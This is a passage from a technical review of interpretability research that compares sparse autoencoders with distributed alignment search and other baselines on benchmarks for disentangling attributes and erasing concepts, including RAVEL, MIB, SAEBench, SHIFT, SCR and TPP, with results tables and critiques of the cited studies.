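| Verb | 52.3 | 51.3 | 8.8 | 90.2 |
| Physical object | 38.1 | 84.0 | 33.9 | 88.0 |
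| Occupation | 38.7 | 64.9 | 28.5 | 83.4 |

On average, multi-task DAS changed the target attribute of a new entity only 32% of the time, compared with 48% for basic DAS. It still has the higher Disentangle score because its Isolation is 88, compared with 65. This looks like a good tradeoff for cities, but for verbs multi-task DAS rarely changes the target, and its Disentangle score of 49.5 is close to that of an edit that does nothing. Cause and Isolation are worth checking separately before using these edits, since their average gives equal weight to changing an attribute and leaving the others alone.

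Multi-task DAS does better in the Context setting mainly because its Cause score rises to 48%. So the subspaces work better for known entities in new sentences than for new entities. If a subspace represented an attribute in general, it should also work for entities outside the training set.

### Attributes that resist separation

Huang and colleagues also measured how often an edit for one city attribute changed each of the others. With basic DAS, changing the continent also changed the time zone in 62% of cases. Many time zones in the data begin with a continent's name, as in "Asia/Shanghai", so the two answers often share their first word. Multi-task DAS removed most side effects of this kind.

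It separated language from continent, but could not fully separate country from language or latitude from longitude. All five methods that used labels to find their components had trouble with the same pairs, although their training objectives differ. This suggests that the difficulty comes from the model rather than from any one method. Huang and colleagues compare it to the ripple effects seen when editing one fact in a model also changes related facts.

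Isolation can hide a pair like this because it is an average. A city has five attributes besides its country, so a country edit that always changed the language but left the other four alone would still have an Isolation of 80. Isolation can also be high when edits rarely change their target. In the Context setting, the language edits of multi-task DAS had an Isolation of 90.3 but changed the language only 20% of the time.

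A perfect score may also not be desirable. To get one after an edit that moves Paris to Japan, the model would have to output that Paris is in Japan but still in Europe, and that its people still speak French. A model that derives the continent from the country would fail the Isolation test even if the edit changed only the country. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that complete separation may be impossible in a given model, and they treat failures to separate two attributes as evidence about how the model organises its knowledge.

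How well the attributes separate also depends on the layer. In the early layers, multi-task DAS found country subspaces that didn't work for new cities. From layer 8 onwards its Cause score was fairly high, while its Isolation score rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to about 0.8 by layer 16, where the Disentangle score was highest. A dictionary trained at an early layer may score badly because the model hasn't yet separated the attributes there. Comparisons between methods are fair only if they use the same layer or each method's best one.

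### Whether a trained subspace is a fair ceiling

DAS is a natural skyline for an SAE because it uses labels to search for the best subspace. But the search can select any direction that changes the answer, even one the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen.

Take an activation with two numbers. Later layers ignore the first number, although it differs between the prompts. The second number would change the answer, but it is zero on every normal prompt. Let the original activation be (−1, 0) and the source activation (1, 0). Replacing the whole activation has no effect, because the two differ only in the number that later layers ignore. But swapping along the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

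$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

and the second number is now 1, so the answer changes. The edit has used information from a disconnected direction to activate a dormant one. It looks as though the experimenter has found where the model represents the attribute, but the model doesn't normally use that direction for it.

Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. They used DAS on the activations inside an MLP, the part of each layer that processes each token separately. DAS found a direction that seemed to represent the order of the names, even though that layer's MLP contributes almost nothing to the task. An MLP's inner activations affect the rest of the model only through one matrix, which maps many directions to zero, so many directions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream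 less prone to this problem. They found a direction for the same attribute there and confirmed its role with further experiments.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so a genuine distributed feature will usually have a component along those directions. The 2023 test for an illusion removes that component and checks whether the edit still works. They say this test can reject good features.

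Their toy example is less convincing than the general argument. It has three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$ and an output of twice the second unit plus the third, so the network copies its input. Makelov and colleagues regard the third unit as an obviously genuine feature. Wu and colleagues remove the part of its direction that the output ignores and find that changing $x$ from 1 to 5 along the remaining direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), moves the output only to 1.8. But they don't rescale that direction to length 1. With a length of 1, the same change moves the output to 5, as it should, so the example gives no reason to reject the third unit.

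Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. In the MLP, the edit produced the intended answer only about 4% of the time, compared with 70% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had mainly measured changes in the logit difference, which can be large even when the answer stays the same. In a second experiment, on recalled facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that a direction fitted this way may work only for that pair, and that DAS needs many training examples and a separate test set.

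RAVEL meets these conditions, since its edits are in the residual stream, the test data is new and an edit succeeds only if the model gives the right answer. This makes the simplest kind of illusion less likely but doesn't exclude it, because a disconnected subspace that reliably distinguishes countries would also do so for new cities. The subspaces DAS found were also large enough to contain one, since those that worked best for most attributes had 512 or 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions.

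More flexible methods make the problem worse. The version of RAVEL that Mueller and colleagues included in *MIB* covers only the continent, country and language of cities. On it, DAS had average success rates of 75, 58 and 63 across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which aren't comparable with the Disentangle scores above. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a version of DAS with a simple non-linear function scored 84, 70 and 72. The gain could mean that the model represents these attributes non-linearly, or that the more flexible method can create effects of its own.

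*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) explains why the score alone can't decide between these possibilities. It proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible non-linear map can match any neural network to any algorithm. In one experiment, such maps reached 100% accuracy on indirect object identification in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. A linear method such as DAS doesn't have this unlimited flexibility, which is a good reason to prefer it as a reference even though it scores lower.

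A method can also score well without separating attributes, even if it uses no non-linear map. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a second network to choose the tokens and the subspace for each edit. They noticed that if this network had access to which attribute the prompt asks about, it could score well on both Cause and Isolation by intervening only when that attribute was the target. They withheld this information, and HyperDAS still scored 84.7 on Llama3-8B, compared with 76.0 for multi-task DAS. Its verb edits had a Cause of 93.0 and an Isolation of 98.9, so the poor verb results on Llama2-7B don't show that these attributes are inseparable in general.

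DAS can also underestimate how well an attribute can be separated, because it is limited to one linear subspace, usually at one token, and its training may not find the best one. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) describes an unsupervised method that divides activation space into regions, each with its own centre and a few directions of variation. With a trained mask to select among these components, the method scored 85.7 for continent on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 84.2 for DAS, and 81.6 compared with 81.1 on Llama-3.1-8B. DAS scored higher for country and language. The leads for continent are small, and Shafran and colleagues compared their validation scores with published DAS scores, so the two methods are best regarded as level on this attribute.

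DAS is therefore a strong reference point but not a true ceiling. If an SAE scores far below it at the same layer and token, there is a better linear edit that the SAE's latents don't provide. This matters to anyone who wants to control the model, whether or not the DAS edit works through the model's usual computation. The gap is harder to interpret for someone who wants to know what the model normally does, because DAS may have created some of the effect that the SAE fails to reproduce.

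## How sparse autoencoders score on separating attributes

After the poor results on Llama2-7B, researchers tested larger SAEs and used trained masks instead of a linear probe to choose latents. These SAEs can often change one attribute while leaving others alone, but they still score well below distributed alignment search (DAS). They also rarely do better than the plain coordinates of the activation, often called neurons.

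### Country and continent in GPT-2 Small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, asked whether public SAEs have one set of latents for a city's country and another for its continent. They compared four SAEs:

- The OpenAI SAE is a TopK SAE by Gao and colleagues.
- The Bloom SAE has the standard ReLU design.
- The Apollo e2e SAE (short for "end-to-end") has an extra loss for changing the model's output probabilities.
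- The Apollo e2e+ds SAE has a further loss for changing the residual stream in later ("downstream") layers.

GPT-2 Small is poor at recalling geography, so Chaudhary and Geiger began every prompt with five solved examples. They kept only cities with single-token names whose country and continent the model gave correctly. This left 40 cities, which form 1,600 pairs if each city can also pair with itself. They used 70% of the pairs for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. Because they split the data by pair, the test cities also appear in training, which makes the task easier than RAVEL's test on new entities.

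They trained one mask to select latents for the country and another for the continent. The same procedure applied to coordinates was the baseline, and DAS was the skyline. These are the results at layer 1, in percent:

| | Country edit: country changes | Country edit: continent stays | Disentangle | Continent edit: continent changes | Continent edit: country stays | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
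| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 94 | 99 | 96 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 49 | 97 | 73 |
| Coordinates | 96 | 46 | 71 | 48 | 97 | 72 |
| Apollo e2e+ds SAE | 86 | 33 | 59 | 32 | 82 | 57 |
| Apollo e2e SAE | 84 | 24 | 54 | 24 | 81 | 52 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 37 | 52 | 45 |

At layer 5, the coordinates scored 73 and 72 on the two edits, the OpenAI SAE scored 70 on both, the Bloom SAE scored 64 and 62, and the Apollo SAEs scored between 39 and 44. DAS stayed at about 95 through the first seven layers, so separate subspaces for country and continent exist. Its score fell in later layers because the model moves the information from the city's name to other tokens.

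The scores of 71 to 73 look like moderate success, but an edit could reach them without separating anything. Suppose that a share $p$ of the pairs have the same continent. Swapping the whole activation always changes the country, and the continent stays right whenever the two cities share it. As a country edit, it therefore scores

$$\frac{1 + p}{2}$$

Doing nothing scores the same as a continent edit, because the country always stays correct and the continent already has the desired value in a share $p$ of cases. If $p$ were 0.46, both would score 73.

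The coordinate masks resemble these two trivial edits. The country mask swapped 89% of the coordinates and the continent mask swapped 12%, and the continent was right a little under half the time in both cases. The OpenAI SAE shows the same pattern: about 70% of the active latents were swapped for the country and 30% for the continent. The tie between the coordinate masks and the SAE therefore probably means that neither separated the two attributes much.

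Another difficulty is that an SAE can lose facts about a city before anyone edits a latent. Chaudhary and Geiger replaced activations with unedited reconstructions and measured how often the model still answered correctly:

| | Layer 1: country | Layer 1: continent | Layer 5: country | Layer 5: continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 95 | 88 | 90 |
| Bloom SAE | 56 | 47 | 77 | 86 |
| Apollo e2e SAE | 67 | 35 | 84 | 76 |
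| Apollo e2e+ds SAE | 1 | 0 | 83 | 61 |

Every SAE lost some knowledge at every layer tested except the last, where the city's token can no longer affect the answer. Even the OpenAI SAE fell to 79% for country and 70% for continent at layer 7.

These losses complicate Chaudhary and Geiger's claim that country and continent are even more entangled in the Bloom and Apollo SAEs than in the coordinates. With the Bloom SAE at layer 1, the model named the right country only 56% of the time without an edit, so a score of 49% after an edit may mostly reflect bad reconstruction. The result for the Apollo e2e+ds SAE at layer 1 is harder to explain, because its reconstructions left almost no city knowledge, yet the model gave the desired country 86% of the time after an edit that should pass through the same decoder. One of the two measurements may be wrong.

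The Apollo SAEs also show that an SAE can preserve facts despite a large reconstruction error. At layer 5, their squared error was more than three times that of the OpenAI SAE, but they preserved nearly as many of the country answers. Chaudhary and Geiger consider this weak evidence that training on the model's outputs helps an SAE keep the information the model uses.

### The SAEBench suite and its version of RAVEL

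The four public SAEs differed in training data and size as well as design. Karvonen and colleagues removed most of these differences by training over 200 SAEs for SAEBench. The suite covers seven architectures: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka and P-anneal, which gradually changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training. Each comes in widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with six target values of L0 from 20 to 640. They trained each SAE on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B or layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, using the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

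The SAEBench version of RAVEL uses two of the five entity types: cities, with the attributes country, continent and language, and Nobel laureates, with the attributes country of birth, field and gender. Karvonen and colleagues kept the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model was most accurate. To select latents, SAEBench trains a mask on 7,000 examples, half of which train it to change the target attribute and half to preserve another one. The score comes from a separate set of 3,000 examples. As in the original, the edit applies only to the last token of the name. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that the entities and templates are specific to Gemma-2-2B, so the test doesn't transfer directly to other models.

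The benchmark also has to deal with the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Let $a$ be the activation for Paris, $\hat a$ its reconstruction, and $\tilde h$ the latents after some of them have received their values from Tokyo. The experimenter can insert the decoded latents alone or add back the original error:

$$a_{\text{without error}} = W_D \tilde h + b_D$$

$$a_{\text{with error}} = W_D \tilde h + b_D + (a - \hat a)$$

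Adding the error back preserves facts about Paris that the SAE missed, which should help Isolation. But it also preserves whatever the SAE missed of the fact that the edit is meant to change. If "France" has a strength of 5 in the activation and the latents capture only 4, removing the latents for France still leaves 1. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding the error lowered the Cause score and often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02, so they left it out.

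The skyline, a multi-task version of DAS combined with a mask, scored 0.87. It trained for ten epochs, compared with two for the SAE masks, because it has more parameters to learn. Some of the gap between the SAEs and the skyline may come from this extra training.

### Which sparse autoencoders do best

In their March 2025 update, Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs score best on RAVEL at a width of 65,000 and an L0 between 40 and 200. ReLU SAEs score worst, and the other designs are often hard to tell apart. The Matryoshka advantage may shrink or disappear at smaller widths, and above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs are often not the best on SAEBench's tests.

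Among later papers that use the test, Korznikov and colleagues report scores of about 0.72–0.74 for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of at least 160. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B activations after whitening, which rescales them so that every direction varies equally. One configuration averaged 0.717 over five training runs, with a Cause score of 0.698 and an Isolation score of 0.736.

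These two components are more informative than their average, because a trivial edit can average about 0.5 by doing well on only one of them. An SAE that scores about 0.7 on both has clearly separated the attributes to some extent. Measured from 0.5, a score of 0.73 covers about three-fifths of the distance to the skyline, whereas the SAEs on Llama2-7B had covered none of it.

RAVEL scores generally rise with L0. Karvonen and colleagues were surprised that SAEs with an L0 above 400 did best. Most researchers use values between 20 and 200, where the latents are easier to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a very sparse SAE has to pack several concepts into each active latent, which makes the concepts harder to edit separately.

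Better reconstruction at high L0 could also explain the trend, since the test leaves out the error term. But adding the error back usually lowered the scores, and it should have raised them if lost information were the main problem. The trend may also arise because the mask has more active latents to select from, which would improve control without making any single latent more meaningful.

The mask appears to contribute a lot. Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder of a BatchTopK SAE at its random starting values, and the SAE still scored 0.63 at an L0 of 160. Training the encoder adds roughly 0.1 to the score, which is less than the frozen SAE's lead over an edit that does nothing. SAEBench also plots PCA as a baseline. PCA reconstructs every activation perfectly, but it uses about as many components on each token as the activation has dimensions, so it isn't a sparse alternative.

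Two changes to SAE training had different effects on RAVEL:

- Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, finished the training of ordinary SAEs with a short stage that also penalised changes to the model's predictions. This substantially raised the RAVEL scores of ReLU SAEs. It also lowered some other SAEBench scores, including the one for removing spurious correlations.
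- *C²R* (2026) describes a penalty that reduces feature absorption and splitting in BatchTopK SAEs. Its RAVEL scores were about the same as those of ordinary BatchTopK SAEs.

The result for *C²R* suggests that absorption isn't the main obstacle to separating these attributes, at least for BatchTopK SAEs. The improvement for ReLU SAEs fits the weak evidence from the Apollo SAEs that training on the model's predictions preserves facts the model uses, and it also means that some of the ReLU SAEs' deficit is easy to fix.

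### Comparing latents with plain coordinates

SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with each other. In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues tested whether SAE latents are better units for editing than the activation coordinates they are computed from. Their track for locating causal variables covers indirect object identification, two-digit addition, simple multiple-choice questions, grade-school science questions and the city part of RAVEL. They used public SAEs from Gemma Scope for Gemma-2-2B and from Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B.

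They trained masks on PCA components as well as on SAE latents and coordinates. For SAEs, they added the reconstruction error back so that an unedited activation stayed exactly the same. Adding the error back removes the main problem with interpreting the GPT-2 Small results.

On RAVEL, Gemma-2-2B answered 70.5% of the questions correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered 66.5%. Mueller and colleagues discarded the questions that the models got wrong. Half of the remaining questions ask about the attribute being edited and half about another attribute. Like the Disentangle score, their score therefore gives equal weight to changing and preserving facts. An edit that does nothing gets about 50. At each layer, Mueller and colleagues tried the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt, and kept the better one.

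*MIB*'s results for locating the position of the correct answer and the carried one in addition also favoured coordinates over SAE latents in nearly every case. The table below gives the scores for the RAVEL attributes and for the answer letter in multiple-choice questions, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Variable | Model | DAS | Coordinates | PCA | SAE latents | Whole vector |
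|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Gemma-2-2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Continent | Llama-3.1-8B | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country | Gemma-2-2B | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Country | Llama-3.1-8B | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Language | Gemma-2-2B | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
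| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Answer letter, simple questions | Gemma-2-2B | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Answer letter, simple questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Answer letter, science questions | Gemma-2-2B | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| Answer letter, science questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |

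The tasks with SAE results cover 16 combinations of variable and model, and the coordinates had the higher average in all 16. The margin was 1 to 4 points on RAVEL and 6 to 14 points on the multiple-choice variables. At the best layer, the SAE latents led by one point in three cases, all on Gemma-2-2B: continent, language and the carried one.

The best-layer scores for the answer letter are not very informative. Copying the whole vector at the last token of the last layer always replaces the answer, because the model computes its prediction from that vector. The averages are more useful because they also cover layers where the answer letter is mixed with other information.

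On RAVEL, the SAEs fail most clearly on country. Their latents averaged 49 and 50, which is no better than doing nothing, and the whole vector scored 49 and 47. DAS scored only 57 and 58, so country is difficult to separate even with a trained subspace. The SAEs did better on continent, where they closed more than half of the gap between 50 and the DAS score.

SAE latents beat PCA components on all six RAVEL comparisons, by 1 to 3 points, but did worse than PCA on the science questions. PCA did badly on the answer letter in simple questions, perhaps because only about 100 examples were available to compute the components.

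*MIB* has no SAE scores for indirect object identification. In that task, Mueller and colleagues tried to separate the subject's identity from its position in the outputs of GPT-2 Small's four S-inhibition heads. They fitted a formula that predicts the logit difference from these two signals, and scored each method by the formula's squared error after an edit. For position, the error was 2.20 for DAS, 2.22 for coordinates and 2.45 for whole heads. For identity, it was 2.08 for DAS, 2.35 for coordinates and 2.82 for whole heads. Coordinates are nearly as good as the subspace DAS trains for position, but not for identity.

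### Non-linear methods in the 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task invited researchers to improve on these results. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, one team entered the causal variable track with two extensions of DAS. The simpler one passes the learned features through tanh, which squeezes each value between −1 and 1. The other adds a small neural network that mixes the features during training.

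On the RAVEL attributes, the simpler method beat DAS by 9 to 12 points on Llama-3.1-8B, and adding the network did not increase that lead. Gains over DAS were smaller on other tasks. For the position of the correct answer in simple questions, the version with the network averaged 81 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 77 for DAS. For the carried one in addition, the simpler version scored 53 and DAS scored 54.

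These gains could occur even if the model stores the facts linearly. The small network is used only during training, so if the final edit uses an ordinary subspace, at least part of the gain must come from finding a better subspace than DAS did. The shared task didn't test this explanation.

Nobody entered an SAE in the shared task, so it provides no new SAE scores, but it does add a stronger method to compare SAEs with. On Llama-3.1-8B, the SAE latents trail DAS by 8 to 11 points on the three city attributes, and the simpler non-linear method by 17 to 20.

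### Why the numbers differ between studies

An SAE can score 49 in one study and 73 in another without being worse, because the studies differ in many ways at once. All scores below are in percent:

| | Huang and colleagues | Chaudhary and Geiger | SAEBench | *MIB* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama2-7B | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Choice of latents | Linear probe | Trained mask | Trained mask | Trained mask |
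| Reconstruction error | Left out | Apparently left out | Left out | Added back |
| Attributes | All five entity types | Country and continent | Three for cities, three for laureates | Continent, country, language |
| Layer | One per entity type | Layer 1 | Layer 12 | Average over layers |
| SAE | 49 | 43–73 | 72–74 (BatchTopK) | 49–64 |
| Coordinates | 54 | 71 | No score | 53–68 |
| Supervised subspace | 60 | 94 | 87 | 57–75 |

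The choice of attributes can affect scores as much as the choice of SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, latents from the same collection of SAEs scored 64 for continent and 49 for country in *MIB*. A laureate's gender and field are probably easier to separate than a city's country and language, so including laureates may raise the SAEBench average. On GPT-2 Small, cities that share a continent raise the scores by making trivial edits look successful.

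Scores also depend heavily on how the experimenter selects latents. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that the latents that best predict a behaviour are generally not the ones that change it. They ablated single latents in four combinations of model and SAE. When an ablation had an effect, an estimate based on the gradient of the output correctly predicted its direction in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe. Sets of latents chosen by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts. The probe used on Llama2-7B therefore probably understated what its SAEs could do, although the later SAEs were also larger and better trained.

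*MIB* averages over layers, including some where the model hasn't yet recalled a fact or has already moved it elsewhere, which lowers its scores relative to the others. DAS's scores drop too, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the size of any score.

The gap between SAEs and supervised subspaces appears in all four studies, across four models and several generations of SAEs. The ranking of SAE designs is less certain. The TopK design did best on GPT-2 Small and ReLU did worst in SAEBench, but the four public SAEs differed in too many other ways for a controlled comparison.

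The finding that latents are no better than coordinates is also fairly robust. Lost information can't explain it in *MIB*, which added the reconstruction error back. But the finding concerns only control. Karvonen and colleagues found that a language model could describe SAE latents much more accurately than plain coordinates, so latents may still be better for reading activations.

Mask training may also put SAEs at a disadvantage. A coordinate has some value on every example, so every pair of cities helps determine whether the mask should include it. A latent for French cities affects the edit only when at least one of the two cities is French, so far fewer pairs are informative about it. *MIB* trained its RAVEL masks on about 30,000 examples in a single pass. Training the masks for longer, or choosing pairs that activate each relevant latent more often, would show how much of the gap comes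 from how the masks select latents.

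## Removing one concept from a probe: the SCR and TPP tests

RAVEL tests whether an SAE's latents can replace one value of an attribute with another. SAEBench also includes two tests that delete a concept, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP). Both set a few latents to zero and measure how the accuracy of linear probes changes. They are based on SHIFT, a method in which a person looked through latents and removed the ones that made a profession classifier depend on gender. Matryoshka SAEs do best on both tests, while most other designs get worse at separating concepts as their dictionaries grow.

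### The SHIFT method

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) designed SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) to repair a classifier that has learned the wrong thing from its training data. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender, and trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did.

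To find out what the classifier had learned, they tested it on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Its answers matched the profession in 61.9% of cases and the gender in 87.4%, so it had mostly learned to recognise gender.

SHIFT repairs the classifier in four steps:

1. Find the latents that affect the classifier most. Marks and colleagues used SAEs at many places in the model and estimated the effect of zeroing each latent from gradients, which gave them 67 latents.
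2. Have a person judge each latent from the ordinary text on which it is most active and the tokens whose probabilities it changes most. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased data while those latents stay at zero.

One of the latents they removed was active on female-related words in women's biographies and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. One they kept was active on words such as "nurse" and "RN". These are the results on the balanced set, in percent, where the worst group is the one of the four with the lowest profession accuracy:

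| | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Zeroing 55 latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Ablating 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender without using any labels that distinguish gender from profession. Afterward, the classifier's predictions matched gender close to half the time, which is the rate expected from guessing. Removing the features a person chose worked as well on average as removing features chosen with such labels, and better for the group with the lowest accuracy.

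Neurons did much worse, and almost none were interpretable enough for a person to judge. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to neurons, because a concept may be spread across many more neurons than latents. In another experiment in the same paper, fewer than 100 latents and error terms explained most of the model's performance on a grammar task, while explaining half of it took around 1,500 neurons. Removing more than 55 neurons might have narrowed the gap.

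### Spurious Correlation Removal

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) turned SHIFT into a score for comparing SAEs. This version needs only one SAE at one layer. In the original professor and nurse setting, zeroing latents in a single TopK SAE raised profession accuracy from 59% to 90%. The 16 ReLU SAEs of the SHIFT setup reached 88%.

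Two versions of the test also replace the person who judges the latents. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rates how closely each latent is related to gender or profession. Its ratings agreed only moderately with human ones, and it sometimes missed a connection. In the other, a probe trained on gender selects the latents. Scores with and without Claude's filter had a correlation of 0.81, and SAEBench uses the version without it, which is faster and cheaper.

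The SAEBench version works as follows:

1. Choose two professions and build a biased set, which has only male professors and female nurses, and a balanced set with all four combinations.
2. Train a linear probe on the biased set.
3. Train another probe to predict gender, and use it to select the $N$ latents most closely connected to gender.
4. Set those latents to zero, decode the rest, and add back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.
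5. Measure how accurately the biased probe, with its weights unchanged, predicts profession on the balanced set.

SAEBench repeats this for four pairs of professions and four pairs of Amazon Reviews product categories, where a review's positive or negative sentiment replaces gender. It uses values of $N$ from 5 to 500 and mainly reports results for $N = 20$, which is few enough latents for a person to inspect.

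The selection in step 3 uses an attribution score for each latent:

$$I_i = (d_i \cdot w)\,(\bar h_i^{+} - \bar h_i^{-})$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction and $w$ contains the weights of the gender probe, so $d_i \cdot w$ is how far one unit of the latent moves the probe's output. The other factor is the difference between the latent's average activation on texts with and without the attribute. Here is an invented example for a probe that detects biographies of women:

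| Latent active on | $d_i \cdot w$ | Average for women | Average for men | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "she" and "her" | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.52 |
| "he" and "his" | −0.7 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.26 |
| Nursing | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Dates | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

With $N = 2$, the test would remove the two pronoun latents. The latent for dates also moves the probe's output, but by the same amount for men and women, so removing it wouldn't remove information about gender.

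The SCR score compares the improvement with the largest improvement possible:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{abl}}$ are the biased probe's accuracies before and after the ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the desired concept. On Pythia-70M, with professors and nurses, the biased probe started at 72% for profession and 77% for gender. With the best SAE, these became 91% and 52%. If the probe trained on profession reached 93%, as the comparable classifier did in the SHIFT experiment, the score would be

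$$\frac{0.91 - 0.72}{0.93 - 0.72} \approx 0.90$$

If an SAE had latents that mixed gender with nursing, removing them might lower the profession accuracy to 68%, for a score of about −0.19.

The test works only if the biased probe has learned both concepts, because removing gender would not improve a probe that had learned only profession. In half of the balanced set, the male professors and female nurses, both concepts lead to the same answer. In the other half, the female professors and male nurses, each answer can match only one concept, so the probe's accuracies for profession and gender can add up to at most 150%. The Pythia-70M probe was near this limit, with 72% and 77%, so removing gender could improve its profession accuracy only by changing which concept determined its answers in the second half.

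Karvonen and colleagues had to tune the training to get a biased probe that used both profession and gender. With a large training batch on Gemma-2-2B, the probe's gender accuracy was below 55%, so they used smaller batches. The probe still relied more on profession (86% accuracy) than on gender (64%) for professors and nurses. In the 2024 experiments they therefore reversed the test for Gemma-2-2B and removed profession to improve gender accuracy, which rose to 83%. The "spurious" concept in this test is whichever one the experimenter wants to remove.

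The biased probe's accuracy before ablation also affects the score's precision, because the score's denominator is the gap between that accuracy and the ideal probe's. An error of one point in the accuracy after ablation changes the score by about 0.05 when the gap is 21 points, and by 0.2 when it is 5 points.

SCR, the automatic version of SHIFT, needs gender labels to select the latents, whereas a person using SHIFT doesn't need to know in advance that gender is the problem. A high score therefore shows that the SAE has latents that can remove gender, but not that someone without those labels would find them. Such a person may well find them, though, since the language model judged most of the automatically selected latents to be interpretable.

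Some of the shortfall from a perfect score may also come from the probe rather than the SAE. In the SHIFT experiment, retraining the classifier after the ablation raised profession accuracy from 88.5% to 93.1%. The remaining activations still contained information about profession that the classifier hadn't used well with its old weights. SCR has no retraining step, so this unused information would lower the score as if the SAE had failed to separate the concepts.

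### Targeted Probe Perturbation

SCR needs texts that each have two labels, such as profession and gender, while TPP needs only texts sorted into classes. For TPP, SAEBench uses five professions from Bias in Bios and five product categories from Amazon Reviews, and trains a separate probe for each class, such as one that classifies texts as accountant or not accountant.

The test then selects the $N$ latents with the highest attribution for each class. It excludes latents with a large negative attribution because they don't support the class. It sets one class's latents to zero, measures the accuracy of every probe, and repeats this for the other classes. Ideally, removing the accountant latents would lower the accuracy of the accountant probe without affecting the others.

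Here are some invented accuracies for three classes:

| Latents removed | Accountant probe | Dentist probe | Filmmaker probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Accountant | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Dentist | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Filmmaker | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The targeted probes lose 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10, which averages 0.20. The six other combinations lose 0.06 in total, or 0.01 on average. The TPP score is the difference, 0.19.

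The printed formula in SAEBench gives this result with the opposite sign. Let $A_j$ be the original accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after removing the latents for class $i$:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_{i,j} - A_j) - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_{i,j} - A_j)$$

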